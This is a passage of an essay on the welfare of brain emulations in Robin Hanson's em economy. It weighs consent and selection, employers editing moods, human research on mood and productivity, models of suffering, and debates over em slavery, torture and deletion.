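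Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the reverse in 1991. They made rats eat eagerly by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, then watched the rats' faces as they tasted sugar. The stimulation did not increase signs of pleasure and, if anything, increased signs of disgust. In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used laser light to activate part of the amygdala whenever a rat touched a rod that gave electric shocks. Some rats kept returning to the rod and shocking themselves.

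Berridge calls the motivational pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". Dopamine drives much of the wanting, while small "hotspots" that respond to opioids and other chemicals can intensify liking. The distinction is well established in rodents, but the evidence in humans is more mixed. Sebastian Korb and colleagues (2020) gave volunteers a drug that blocks dopamine, a drug that blocks opioids, or a placebo. Both drugs reduced the effort people made for a reward, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions when they received it, as Berridge would predict. Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. In a 2019 music experiment by Laura Ferreri and colleagues, a drug that raises dopamine increased the pleasure listeners reported and a drug that blocks it reduced that pleasure, which suggests that dopamine contributes to some human enjoyment.

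None of these experiments measured the wish to go on living. Berridge's "wanting" is a pull towards a particular reward, often triggered by a sight or smell, and a person can feel it while sincerely wishing not to. The wish to live also depends on plans, fears and attachments to other people. The rats at the shock rod show that an animal can pursue something that hurts it, but we can't infer from them how common such a mismatch is among people who say they want to live, or how easily an employer could find someone who has it.

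### An em who dreads every day

Philosophers say a life is at the "neutral level" when it is neither better nor worse, for whoever lives it, than no life at all. Some, including John Broome, deny that existing can be better for a person than never existing, because someone who never exists can't be worse off. They can still ask whether a life contains more good than bad. Both approaches require deciding what to measure.

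Suppose an emulated accountant called Ruth wakes each morning in an attractive virtual flat and dreads the day. She works twelve hours and has four to herself. Whenever someone offers to delete her painlessly, she refuses.

Ruth's refusal to be deleted suggests that her life is worth continuing, but the neutral level concerns whether it was worth starting. The philosopher David Benatar draws this distinction, and many people recognize it. A translator who joined the discussion between Hanson and Armstrong had a spouse, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die. But the translator could not say whether the good had outweighed the bad over 56 years, and would have asked anyone proposing to create a second person to live the same life why on earth they wanted to. A better test for Ruth would be whether she would create a copy to live through exactly the same days, which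 she might refuse as firmly as she refuses deletion.

Ruth's own report would depend on the question. She would say that this morning was awful, but if someone asked at bedtime whether she was glad to be alive, she might say yes and mean it. Memory can mislead people even about brief experiences, as Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues showed in 1993. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they endured the same 60 seconds followed by another 30, during which the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one because it had ended slightly better. If Ruth's evenings were pleasant, she might remember her days as better than they had felt.

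Hanson still makes a good case for listening to her. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, he asks people inclined to reject an em future to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents and see what they enjoy and take pride in. He compares such critics to parents thinking of disowning a child. If the critics still want to reject that future after a careful look, he says, he can't be confident that they are wrong.

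A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter for how well a life goes, would score each of Ruth's hours by how it felt, with zero for an hour that feels neither good nor bad, and add up the scores. If she spends her first two working hours in dread at −3 each, then becomes absorbed in the accounts and spends her other fourteen waking hours at +1, her day totals +8. If the dread lasts for all twelve working hours, leaving only four hours at +1, the total is −32. Ruth wakes with the same dread and gives the same refusal in both cases. Engineers could record every state of an emulated brain, but nobody knows how to convert that record into a score for how it feels, or how many mild hours make up for one terrible one.

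People who disagree about Ruth may be disagreeing about what makes a life good. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, her wish to live counts directly towards her life being good, and the only question is whether it outweighs her wish for the working day to be over. If a good life consists of feeling good, her wish to live is only evidence that she feels good. Hanson's argument from choice is much stronger on the first view, and Armstrong's point about selection weakens it most on the second.

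### How much evidence survives selection

Defenders of Hanson can reasonably reply to Armstrong that a wish to live is evidence of a good life, though imperfect, and that other choices could strengthen that evidence. An em who hated her life would have little reason to want more copies of herself to live it. She also wouldn't want to run faster, since that would give her more hours of experience per hour of clock time. If most ems wanted both, it would be odd to insist that they were miserable.

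A sceptic in the same debate asked what could count against this. Once copying begins, the ems who want copies multiply, so an observer would expect to find many ems who want them however bad conditions are. One defender answered that it would be relevant if owners made most copies without asking the ems. That is a fair answer about slavery, but it doesn't help us interpret the wishes of ems who are willing to be copied.

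In the earlier example, one emulated lawyer would accept a wage of 12, and a rival took over the profession by accepting 10.5. Suppose the first lawyer's life reaches the neutral level at a wage of exactly 12. Her rival may be a more cheerful person who reaches it at 10.5. Or she may enjoy life no more than the first lawyer does, but cling to it so strongly that she will put up with a life below neutral. Lenders would see the same bid in both cases and have no reason to care which was true.

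Even if the rival is the cheerful woman, the wage falls until her life is only just worth living. If the rival is the woman who clings to life, it falls until her life is worse than not existing. Both results assume that wages stop falling because nobody will accept less. If they stop because of the cost of hardware, ems can do better. A woman whose life would be worth living at a wage of 8 can't earn less than the 10 it costs to run her, so her life is better than barely worth living. Hanson's economy is most hopeful if enough people love the life so much that they would work for less than it costs to run them.

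A simple model illustrates how much selection matters. Suppose that a person's willingness to live as an em is the sum of how much she enjoys the life and how strongly she clings to it regardless, and that the two vary independently across people, following bell curves of equal width. At the starting wage, the average person finds the life neutral and is only just willing to live it. If employers select someone whose willingness is 6 points above average, then on average 3 of those points will come from enjoyment and 3 from clinging. Her wish to live is therefore evidence that she enjoys em life more than most people would. But if competition then worsens conditions by the full 6 points she will tolerate, she ends up 3 points below neutral. If hardware costs stop the fall after 2 points, she ends up 1 point above neutral.

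The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Selection weakens the evidence most when employers have to search hard for willing workers and wages fall to the lowest level those workers will accept. Hanson told the reading group that if a large share of people would make copies who earned low wages, finding willing ems would take little selection. Their wish to live would then mean roughly what it means in ordinary people. Twenty years earlier, though, in *Extropy*, he had relied on selection because so few suitable people would work for subsistence, which would make the willingness of those selected weaker evidence.

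Some choices would still be informative because they have little effect on who gets copied. An em with a free evening could spend it awake, or pause herself until morning and save the money. A retired em could spend her savings on more experience or leave them to someone else. Ems regularly skipping their free time, or retiring only to switch themselves off, would be evidence that their lives were bad. Paying for extra waking hours that brought them no income would support Hanson's view. Neither test is perfect, since an em who clings to life while working would probably do so in retirement too.

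### Agreeing on behalf of a copy

The argument from choice treats the original's decision as the copy's too. This is in some ways more reasonable than it sounds, because a copy, unlike a child, begins life remembering that she agreed to be created. The original also knows the copy's tastes and fears far better than any parent knows an unborn child's.

But the lawyer in Hanson's example consents knowing that she, not the copy, will keep the spouse and the job. A fairer procedure would ask for her consent before she knew whether she would be the original or a copy. With one copy, she would face an even chance of waking up as the one who had lost her marriage, and with 999 copies the chance would be 99.9%. If she would agree only because the original is safe, her agreement is weak evidence that a copy's life is worth living.

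It also matters how much she cares about the copies. The participant in *Superintelligence 18* who expected egoists to be the first to volunteer added that, at low wages, some ems would also accept drastic experiments on their own minds if the alternative was starvation. A promise not to leave them in abject pain might be enough to persuade them. Consent is flawed in both cases, because the egoist agrees to something that will happen to someone else and the starving em has no tolerable alternative.

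Copying also lets an employer repeat an offer until some copies of a worker accept it. In the *Extropy* essay, Hanson mentions that experimenters could rerun an em from an identical starting point. A recruiter could do the same to make an offer to a hundred fresh copies of one woman, with small changes in wording or mood. If 97 refused and three agreed, he could delete the 97 and staff a firm with copies of the three. Every worker there would correctly remember agreeing, even though the original woman would nearly always have refused.

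A copy can also change her mind. She may have agreed to a year of tax returns and find after a month that she can't bear it. The original's consent was a prediction about how the copy would feel, and the copy now knows how she does feel. Parents make similar predictions about their children, and societies allow this partly because children grow up and can leave. A copy who could retire on savings would have a comparable freedom, and if she kept working, that would be evidence that the prediction was right. A copy who earns barely enough to keep running has no savings, so her only way to leave the job may be to stop existing.

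## Which moods a competitive economy would select

An em's choices are an unreliable guide to how her life feels, and her feelings can be changed after the scan. Ruth, the emulated accountant who dreads her working day, is software, so an engineer could edit the dread. Her employer would have a reason to remove it if it slowed her down, but might prefer to increase it if it made her check her figures more carefully.

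In a passage of *Superintelligence* titled *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to judge emulations' lives by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. An emulation's hedonic tone, or how pleasant or unpleasant its experience feels, would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. An em could therefore be miserable in a beautiful virtual office or happy working long hours. In an unregulated economy, investors who owned ems would choose whatever moods brought the highest return, so whether ems enjoyed their lives would depend on which moods made them most productive in their jobs.

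Ems who owned themselves would face similar pressure. Competition would remove what Hanson calls frills, including good moods that didn't pay for themselves.

### Why human happiness is a poor guide

Most people say they are fairly happy. Bostrom cites surveys in which people around the world rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people have recently felt various good and bad emotions give a similar result, a net score of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. People in richer countries are somewhat happier.

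Bostrom offers these figures as a rough guide to how people feel during working hours, but they cover life as a whole. Alex Bryson and George MacKerron (2017) looked at work directly, using a phone app that asked tens of thousands of people in Britain, at random moments, what they were doing and how happy they felt. Paid work ranked 39th of 40 activities, above only being ill in bed. People were only about 7 or 8% less happy when working than when not working, so most people at work were far from miserable. Still, an em who worked nearly all the time would spend less time on the activities people enjoy most.

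Bostrom doesn't think such figures apply to ems, mainly because their moods would be adjustable. He considers a better argument for optimism, which is that if moderate happiness has helped people in most times, places and occupations, perhaps it would help ems too. But happiness may have helped for reasons that no longer apply, and a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the African savannah might not suit an edited mind in a virtual office.

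Cheerfulness may have evolved as a social signal. Someone in a good mood seems healthy, well liked and confident about the future, which makes others want them as a friend or ally. If so, evolution may have made people more cheerful than their practical work requires. Employers of emulations could remove the extra cheerfulness in jobs where workers don't need to impress anyone.

Bostrom suggests that joyful workers might waste energy or have too many flights of fancy for most jobs. The most productive attitude could be a sullen or anxious determination to get on with the work and avoid mistakes. He asks the reader to imagine running up a steep treadmill, gasping for breath and wishing never to have been born, with no break until death, more than 49 years away. He says nobody knows enough to rule this outcome out, though he doesn't predict it.

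His hopeful case is equally conditional, since it depends on cheap virtual luxury and on which mood is most productive. If joyful eagerness turned out to be the best mood for most jobs, he thinks the em era could be close to paradise.

### The case for contented workers

Hanson's optimism relies more on the kind of people who become ems and the conditions they work in. In a passage of his book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson writes that ems would be free from hunger, pain and sickness. He adds that automation would take over the dullest tasks, leaving most jobs at least modestly challenging, and that being poor would hurt less because nearly everyone else would be poor too. Ems could also have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement.

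Caplan thinks Hanson greatly overstates ems' quality of life. He argues that ems would escape pain and exhaustion only if the people running them wanted them to, and that threats of pain could help make them work. He also doubts that the typical em would be the rounded person Hanson describes. He expects employers to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint.

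Caplan's second criticism partly supports Hanson's view. A person with few interests outside work loses little by working twelve hours a day. But she would also gain little from good entertainment, so her contentment would have to come from the job itself. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* made a similar point about luxury, arguing that ems who paid attention to beautiful surroundings would lose out to those who ignored them and concentrated on their work. Another reply there was that luxury matters less to happiness than having something to be enthusiastic about.

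Hanson also expects existing human drives to remain useful. Pride in a skill and the wish for a colleague's respect already motivate people. Scanning would copy these drives without extra work, and early engineers could not easily replace them. This argument weakens over the em era as engineers learn more. It also implies that early ems would keep anxiety and boredom along with pride.

Workaholics selected for copying would not necessarily be happy. Commenters on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, distinguished workaholics who are "just having fun that other people happen to value" from those who work to keep bad memories or anxieties away. An employer looking only at output might copy either. Another commenter suspected that many workaholics want to rise above their peers and would lose heart among a billion copies of themselves. A less ambitious person who could bear being ordinary might do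 better.

Employers have a reason to prefer workers who enjoy their work, because those workers may accept lower pay. In the earlier example, one emulated lawyer would accept a wage of 12 and another 10.5. Suppose the first dislikes the work and wants the extra money for evenings that make up for it, while the second enjoys the work. The first would have to produce over 14% more to be equally good value. The second lawyer's advantage disappears if the first is one of those who would accept any terms to stay alive, or if she has no say over her wage.

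Employers could also choose a mood without editing anyone's brain. An Overcoming Bias commenter imagined giving an em a month in a simulated paradise and three weeks of motivational training, then saving her state. Each job would go to a fresh copy made from that state, so the worker would always be rested and eager. The preparation would take about 51 days, but spread over 10,000 one-day jobs, it would add only about seven minutes to each.

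Each copy would remember a wonderful holiday, but it would forget whatever it learned on the job and would know that it was going to end afterwards. An employer might therefore prefer a worker who kept learning, especially where experience with particular customers mattered. The method would work for any mood. If accountants did their best work the night before an important inspection, an employer could save a copy of Ruth on that night and start each day from that copy.

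### Mood and output in human workers

Several experiments suggest that happier people get more done. In four experiments, Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi (2015) paid more than 700 people to add up columns of two-digit numbers for ten minutes. In three of the experiments, the researchers first tried to cheer up some participants, for example with a comedy clip or with chocolate, fruit and drinks. These participants solved about 12% more sums than the others. They attempted more sums but were no more accurate. In the fourth experiment, people who had recently experienced a bereavement or serious illness in the family were less happy and solved fewer sums.

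Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward (2023) found an effect of similar size in a real workplace. They followed about 1,800 sales staff at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months and asked them every week how happy they were. Good sales can also make people happy, so the researchers used the effect of local weather on workers' moods to estimate how mood affected sales. They estimated that happier workers sold about 13% more. These workers made more calls per hour and turned more of them into sales.

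Customers can hear a salesperson's mood, so this result fits Bostrom's idea that cheerfulness is a social signal. Clerical work may be different. Jooa Julia Lee, Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats (2014) examined nearly 600,000 loan-processing tasks by 111 employees of a Japanese bank. For each additional inch of rain in a day, workers took about 1.3% less time per task. The researchers think workers were less distracted by thoughts of going outside, so low mood may not be the cause. An employer of ems could use both findings by simulating rainy weather for loan processors and sunny weather for salespeople.

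Low mood can also improve attention to detail. Joseph Forgas, Liz Goldenberg and Christian Unkelbach (2009) put ten small ornaments on the counter of a Sydney shop and asked 73 customers, as they left, which ones they remembered. Customers recalled about three times as many ornaments on rainy days with sombre music playing as on sunny days with cheerful music. The sample was small, and because weather and music changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

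Fear may make people more careful too. Oliver Robinson, Marissa Krimsky and Christian Grillon (2013) gave healthy volunteers a repetitive task in which they had to press a key for most symbols but not for a rare one. They made fewer mistaken presses when they might receive an electric shock at any moment. The volunteers resembled Bostrom's anxious worker, although their task lasted minutes instead of years.

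Larger reviews of research find weaker and more mixed relationships. Timothy Judge and colleagues (2001) combined 312 samples totaling 54,417 workers and found a correlation of 0.30 between job satisfaction and performance. Part of that correlation may arise because doing well makes workers more satisfied. Matthijs Baas, Carsten De Dreu and Bernard Nijstad (2008) combined 102 results on mood and creativity. People in a good mood were slightly more creative than people in a neutral mood (a correlation of 0.15), while people in a bad mood were about as creative as the neutral group. Among good moods, excited happiness helped more than calm contentment.

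The happiest people may not be the best workers. Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas (2007) analysed survey answers from 118,519 people and found that those just below the top of the happiness scale had the highest incomes and the most education, while the very happiest had the best close relationships. If this pattern held for ems, employers might choose a mood that was good but somewhat below the best available.

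In today's economy, a difference of a few per cent in output matters little. If anyone could copy the best worker, a slightly more productive mood could spread to nearly everyone in a trade, whether it was joy or dread. Small effects of mood on output therefore matter more for ems than for human workers, and researchers would need to be very sure whether a given mood raises or lowers output.

The human evidence can't provide that certainty. A comedy clip makes people a little happier for a few minutes, while an engineer might hold an em at an emotional extreme for decades. People who work under constant fear also become tired and ill, but an employer could restart an em from a rested state. The experiments measure how moods work in existing brains, and the em's employer would look for ways to change that. An engineer might separate effects that normally go together, producing joy that does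 not distract or vigilance that does not feel like fear.

### Working on gradients of well-being

An em that could only feel pleasant moods would still need to notice mistakes. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering with biotechnology, argues in BLTC's *Superhappiness* (2008) that differences between good feelings could serve this purpose. Suppose Ruth normally feels +8 at work and drops to +5 when she finds an error in the accounts. The drop would give her a reason to correct it without making her feel bad. Pearce likewise thinks a future equivalent of boredom could merely feel less interesting than fascination. He also imagines people finding bliss in studying for sixteen hours a day.

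The proposal requires moods to keep responding to events. A person in unvarying bliss would have no reason to do anything in particular, and Pearce accepts that evolution would select against such people. He also notes that mania impairs judgement and that calm, mystical happiness might lead a civilization to stagnate. An employer would presumably want workers who are happy in an eager, curious way.

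Pearce expects selection to favour happiness because parents who can choose their children's genes will want cheerful children. An employer choosing which em to copy has no parental affection for her. If one version of Ruth had moods ranging from +5 to +8, another had moods ranging from −8 to −5, and both were equally productive, competition alone would give the employer no reason to prefer the first. Even a slight preference for happy workers could then determine which version is copied, because the employer would lose no output by choosing the happier one.

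A standard result about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, seems to support Pearce. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik notes that adding or subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the program's lifespan is fixed. For example, suppose a program can choose a task worth 5 or one worth 3. If a programmer subtracts 6 from both rewards, they become −1 and −3, and the program still chooses the first task.

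But Tomasik doubts that changing the numbers would change how anything feels. As a functionalist, he thinks feelings depend on what a mind's internal processes do. If an injured robot still cried out and urgently sought help, relabelling its signals as positive would not turn its pain into pleasure. He quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert on another difficulty. A robot that enjoyed caring for an injured leg might injure itself for the pleasure. One that enjoyed narrowly avoiding injury might seek out danger.

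Tomasik thinks a functioning civilization probably couldn't eliminate pain, though it could greatly reduce it. People with different usual levels of happiness can do the same jobs, and a good teacher can motivate students by making lessons fun instead of threatening to fail them. This suggests that employers of ems would have some freedom to choose happier workers, even if they couldn't remove every unpleasant feeling.

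Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell University, is more pessimistic in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2022). He cites simulations in which artificial agents performed better when successes and failures produced alternating good and bad states than when they had only good ones. He also questions a proposal he had made with Aman Agarwal that a mind could avoid suffering by no longer identifying with its self-model. A mind that treated its mistakes as nobody's fault might learn poorly from them and cope badly in a crisis.

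Simulated agents can show which pattern of signals helps learning, but not whether the signals have to hurt. Older studies that Tomasik collects suggest that some of the advantage of punishment comes from the information it carries. Rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, but with only two options, learning that one is wrong also reveals that the other is right. When human learners chose among four categories, one 1956 study found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. If an employer could tell Ruth exactly where she went wrong, making the feedback painful might do little more to help her learn.

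### The energy cost of pain and pleasure

Employers might also prefer whichever feelings took less energy to produce. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, asked in a 2012 blog post whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. He imagined hardware that produced as much pleasure as possible per joule, and other hardware that did the same for pain. His essay introduced the names "hedonium" and "dolorium" for them, according to *Hedonium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected, by symmetry, that the first would produce as much pleasure per joule as the second produced pain.

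In animals, the worst pains appear stronger than the greatest pleasures, which may seem to contradict this. A common explanation is that an animal can lose all its future offspring in a second, for example to a predator, but can rarely gain nearly as many that quickly. Strong pain was therefore more useful to its ancestors than equally strong pleasure. An engineer building a mind from scratch would not have to copy that imbalance.

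Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has defined the units. He compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until someone says what counts as one unit of each. Philosophers sometimes define a unit of feeling as the smallest difference a person can notice. But hardware designed to maximize the number of noticeable differences might not produce very intense suffering or enjoyment. Knutsson adds that equal running costs would not imply equal building costs, and that the greatest total pleasure per joule might come from many mild experiences instead of a few intense ones.

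Some suffering-focused writers deny that pleasure and suffering are symmetrical. Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (2022) that people may be motivated mainly by the wish to satisfy bothersome needs. On that view, no pleasure is better than perfect contentment, so nothing could be as good as the worst suffering is bad. An employer could still want contented workers, but giving one em bliss would not make up for another's agony.

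For ordinary emulations, the energy used by different moods may hardly matter. A program that updates every simulated neuron at every step does the same amount of computing whether the em is delighted or in agony. Running costs would differ only if the hardware used extra energy whenever a neuron fired, or if strong feelings required a larger model. Otherwise, the mood in which an em worked best would also be the cheapest per unit of work.

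### A model of feelings in animals

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to work out the balance of suffering and enjoyment from the resources that feeling uses. He pointed out that the human brain is about 2 to 3% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, so consciousness would have to improve survival enough to make up for the energy it uses. He thought it did so through rewards and penalties, such as pleasure in eating and pain from injury, which guide animals in situations too varied for fixed instincts.

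Ng's model supposes that for every animal that reproduces, *n* others fail. Success brings an amount of enjoyment *E*, and each failure brings an amount of suffering *S*. The body spends resources *C*<sub>E</sub> and *C*<sub>S</sub> to produce them, and each additional unit of resources produces less feeling than the last. Natural selection favours the biggest difference between how success and failure feel for a given total cost. This leads to the condition

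*n* × *E*′(*C*<sub>E</sub>) = *S*′(*C*<sub>S</sub>)

where the prime means the extra feeling produced by one more unit of resources. When failure is common, intense suffering is expensive because so many animals experience it. Each failure should therefore hurt less than each success pleases.

Ng concluded that there would still be more suffering overall, because the number of failures would outweigh their lower intensity. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the proof. Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee Ng's conclusion, but it does follow if returns diminish so quickly that even the square of the amount of feeling has diminishing returns.

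The table shows how much this matters when four animals fail for each one that succeeds. The last row uses a cost function from Groff and Ng's paper, and the other rows apply the same condition to different cost functions.

| Feeling produced by resources *C* | Enjoyment from one success | Suffering from four failures | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C*<sup>1/3</sup> | 2*S* | 4*S* | Twice as much suffering |
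| *C*<sup>1/2</sup> | 4*S* | 4*S* | Equal |
| *C*<sup>3/4</sup> | 64*S* | 4*S* | 16 times as much enjoyment |

Nobody knows which function is right. Groff and Ng think a logarithmic one is plausible, partly because people notice differences in proportion to size. Someone who can just tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm line can tell a 100 cm line from one of 110 cm, but not from one of 101 cm. With a logarithmic function and very many failures per success, the average excess of suffering over enjoyment approaches

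ln((α*M* + 1)/2)

where *M* is the amount of resources available per animal for producing feelings and α is how effectively they produce them. Suffering is greater if α*M* is above 1, and enjoyment is greater if it is below 1. Animals capable of more intense feelings would therefore tend to do worse.

The essay *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) gives reasons not to rely on such models even for animals. Most sea turtles die young, but the survivors may live for more than 50 years and need their limbs throughout. A strong sense of pain could help those survivors, and there is no selective pressure to delay it until the dangerous early period has passed. Hunger and anxiety, unlike a one-off penalty, have to continue for as long as the animal needs food or must watch for predators, so their being common is no reason to expect them to weaken.

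Ng's model would apply to ems only if feelings used significant resources in an emulation and worked mainly as rewards for success and penalties for failure. The people or processes designing those feelings would also have to weigh this resource use accurately, and a typical em's career would need a meaningful ratio of failures to successes. For animals, failure means failing to reproduce, and an em that loses a contract or ends after a day's work has not failed in the same sense. Groff and Ng's correction removes a reason to expect mostly suffering in nature, but it gives no direct estimate of suffering among ems.

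The criticism about anxiety may apply more easily to ems. An employer who needed constant vigilance might keep a worker anxious throughout her shift, however unpleasant she found it. But an engineer could try to produce the same attention without the fear, whereas evolution could only modify existing traits.

If feelings did cost employers something, the balance could depend on the job. Suppose an em completes 8, 10 or 15 tasks a day, each equally often, and her employer pays for feelings in proportion to their strength. The employer would spend least if the middle result, 10, felt neutral. Her moods would then be −2, 0 and +5, averaging +1. If she instead completed 5, 10 or 12 tasks, her moods would be −5, 0 and +2, averaging −1. An inventor with many ordinary days and an occasional triumph would therefore be happy on average, while an accountant with many ordinary days and an occasional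 disaster would be unhappy. But if the cost rose with the square of a feeling's strength, both would average zero under the cheapest arrangement.

### The escape hatch

Nobody knows which mood competition would favor, so Bostrom wants somebody or something to have the power to intervene if the em economy became a dystopia. He also suggests letting ems choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing.

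The ability to quit could give employers a reason to keep their workers above that level. Raising or lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change how a program with a fixed lifespan behaves, but it can change the behavior of a program that is able to stop. A program choosing between rewards of 5 and 3 would continue, but if both were lowered by 6, to −1 and −3, it would stop and receive 0. If ems could leave in the same way, an employer who made them miserable would keep losing trained staff.

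The incentive would be weak if the employer lost almost nothing by replacing Ruth. Suppose it could restart her from yesterday's saved state whenever she chose to die. It would lose only one day of her experience, and might accept that loss for a mood that raised her output even slightly. The option to die would create a stronger incentive if each use also prevented the employer from running further copies of her, or triggered an inspection by someone with the power to intervene.

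Ruth would also have to want deletion, and she refuses it even on mornings she dreads. An employer who could adjust her mood could probably also strengthen her fear of death, ensuring that she never chose deletion even though it remained available.

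## Coercion, stolen copies and deletion

An employer who can edit Ruth's fear of death has nearly complete power over her. A thief or sadist with a stolen copy of her would have the same power and could use it even in an economy where the typical worker was content.

In his 1994 Extropy essay, Hanson warned that someone could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence, and that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". Copying would also make torture a more effective way to reshape values, since experimenters could try a hundred methods on a hundred identical victims and keep the copy that gave the result they wanted. Hanson does not advocate this and thinks employers could find willing workers without it. That does not rule out torture by criminals, who might want a password or enjoy the cruelty.

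### Stealing a mind

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says thieves could torture a stolen em for its secrets or make it compete with the original. Even a credible threat to do either would give them power over the original. He expects most ems to guard against theft. The 1994 essay suggests they might keep their brains in physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

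Forced labour would not earn a thief much per copy. In the earlier example, an emulated lawyer costs 10 a year to run and competition has driven the wage down to 10.5. A million stolen lawyers would therefore earn the thief at most half a million a year after running costs, and guarding and hiding them would reduce that further. Interrogating one copy for a few hours, however, might reveal a secret worth far more. If she resisted, the thief could restart her from the moment of the theft, with no memory of the earlier attempts.

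### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson applies the same reasoning to legal slavery. He told io9 that slavery "offers little profit when wages are near subsistence" and that high wages tempted slavers in the past. An owner gains the difference between a worker's wage and her running costs. If a free lawyer earns 100 a year and costs 10 to run, enslaving her saves 90. If she earns 10.5, it saves 0.5, and supervision could easily cost more than that.

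The argument is weaker at the wages Hanson forecasts in his book, which are up to about four times running costs. Enslaving a lawyer who would otherwise earn 40 saves 30, although an owner might have to spend some of that on training. Coercion can also raise profits by making people produce more. If an enslaved lawyer produced 10% more than a free one earning 10.5, her work would bring in 11.55, leaving her owner 1.55 after running costs of 10. If she produced 5% less, it would bring in 9.98 and the owner would lose money. When margins are this thin, a small effect on output could decide whether slavery spreads or dies out.

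Caplan expects coercion to work well on ems. In "Slavery in the Age of Em", a 2016 blog post, Caplan predicts that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He gives five reasons:

- Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
- Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in.
- The only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much she can do, especially if he can choose someone docile.
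- Copying would supply that knowledge. An employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and threaten every other copy with terrible pain for falling short.
- Human control would last, because kindness would cost more as the em economy grew and docile ems would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan was answering Hanson's post *The Future of Slavery*, which reviewed research on the economics of slavery and rejected Caplan's forecast. Hanson accepts that threats of pain can raise output in simple jobs that are easy to check, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. In jobs that needed judgement or care, fear and resentment made slaves work badly, so owners tended to allow them some freedom and a share of their earnings. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so employers could do as well with free workers who owed them money. He also finds that docility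 is associated with neuroticism, which tends to make people less productive.

But Hanson concedes that some em jobs would probably suit full control. If the law allowed slavery, one productive captive em could be enough to fill all those jobs, because her owner could copy her. Past slavers had to capture or raise each person they exploited.

Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, doubted that human owners could supervise fast ems. If ems ran a thousand times faster than humans, an owner who checked on his workers once a day would see each em about once every three years of the em's time. He would have to leave daily control to em managers, who might sympathize with their staff. Caplan's test copies avoid part of this problem for uniform tasks, since the owner needs to measure each task only once, but they would not help much with a job that changes from week to week.

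Hanson also appeals to history, saying that slaves were usually a minority and made up about 10% of the population in the American South. The blog post *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) corrects the second figure, giving at least 25% for Tennessee and 57% for South Carolina. Slavery was therefore much more common than Hanson supposed where the law supported it and plantation work suited it.

Caplan and Hanson disagree most about whether people would sympathize with ems. In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan predicts that people would treat ems worse than animals, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters". He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people stop caring about someone when they learn he is a machine. One reader objected that fiction is very weak evidence and that other stories show people grieving for robots. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that the first scans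 would destroy the brain. Unless they were scanned by force, the first people scanned would therefore have to believe that ems were people and expect decent treatment.

Caplan's scenario might involve less pain than the word "slavery" suggests. He thinks owners would choose docile ems to avoid spending resources on torture. The main victims would then be the test copies and the few ems who disobeyed. Caplan sees no harm even to them, because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

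### Cruelty for its own sake

The argument about profit doesn't cover owners who hurt people for other reasons. Hanson came to think such reasons mattered a great deal in the American South. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, he describes reading a collection of slave owners' advice to one another from the mid-1800s. He had assumed that owners used pain mostly to get more work. The book gave him the impression that they used it more often to enforce many rules about sleep, washing, clothes, cooking, church and marriage, few of which had much to do with output. He suspects the owners wanted to display dominance, though they said the rules were for the slaves' own good.

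Some slave owners also let overseers punish as they liked and refused to hear complaints, so a few overseers who beat and raped could cause a great deal of suffering even if most were restrained. A million copies of one docile worker at an em company would face a similar danger from any manager with access to them.

Hanson reasons that if such cruelty is inefficient, a more competitive world will have less of it. This is plausible for companies that must make a profit to survive, but it does not apply to a rich sadist who pays for torture out of other income, or to a government punishing dissidents. One of Caplan's readers imagined a religious group that obtained a copy of someone it considered a sinner and ran the copy in a permanent hell.

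The cost might not deter people who want to torture emulations in private. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If emulations ever became that efficient, the 900 or so kilowatt-hours an American household uses each month could run around 60 of them continuously. Early emulations would need vastly more power, which would make private torture expensive and easier for inspectors to notice.

### Copies that last a day

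Employers might also end large numbers of lives without wishing to hurt anyone. In Slate Star Codex, Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and does not need to remember the previous day's patients. Her employer lets her sleep for one night and saves her state. A copy made from that state operates until she is tired, then the employer deletes her and starts another rested copy, so that no copy ever needs to sleep.

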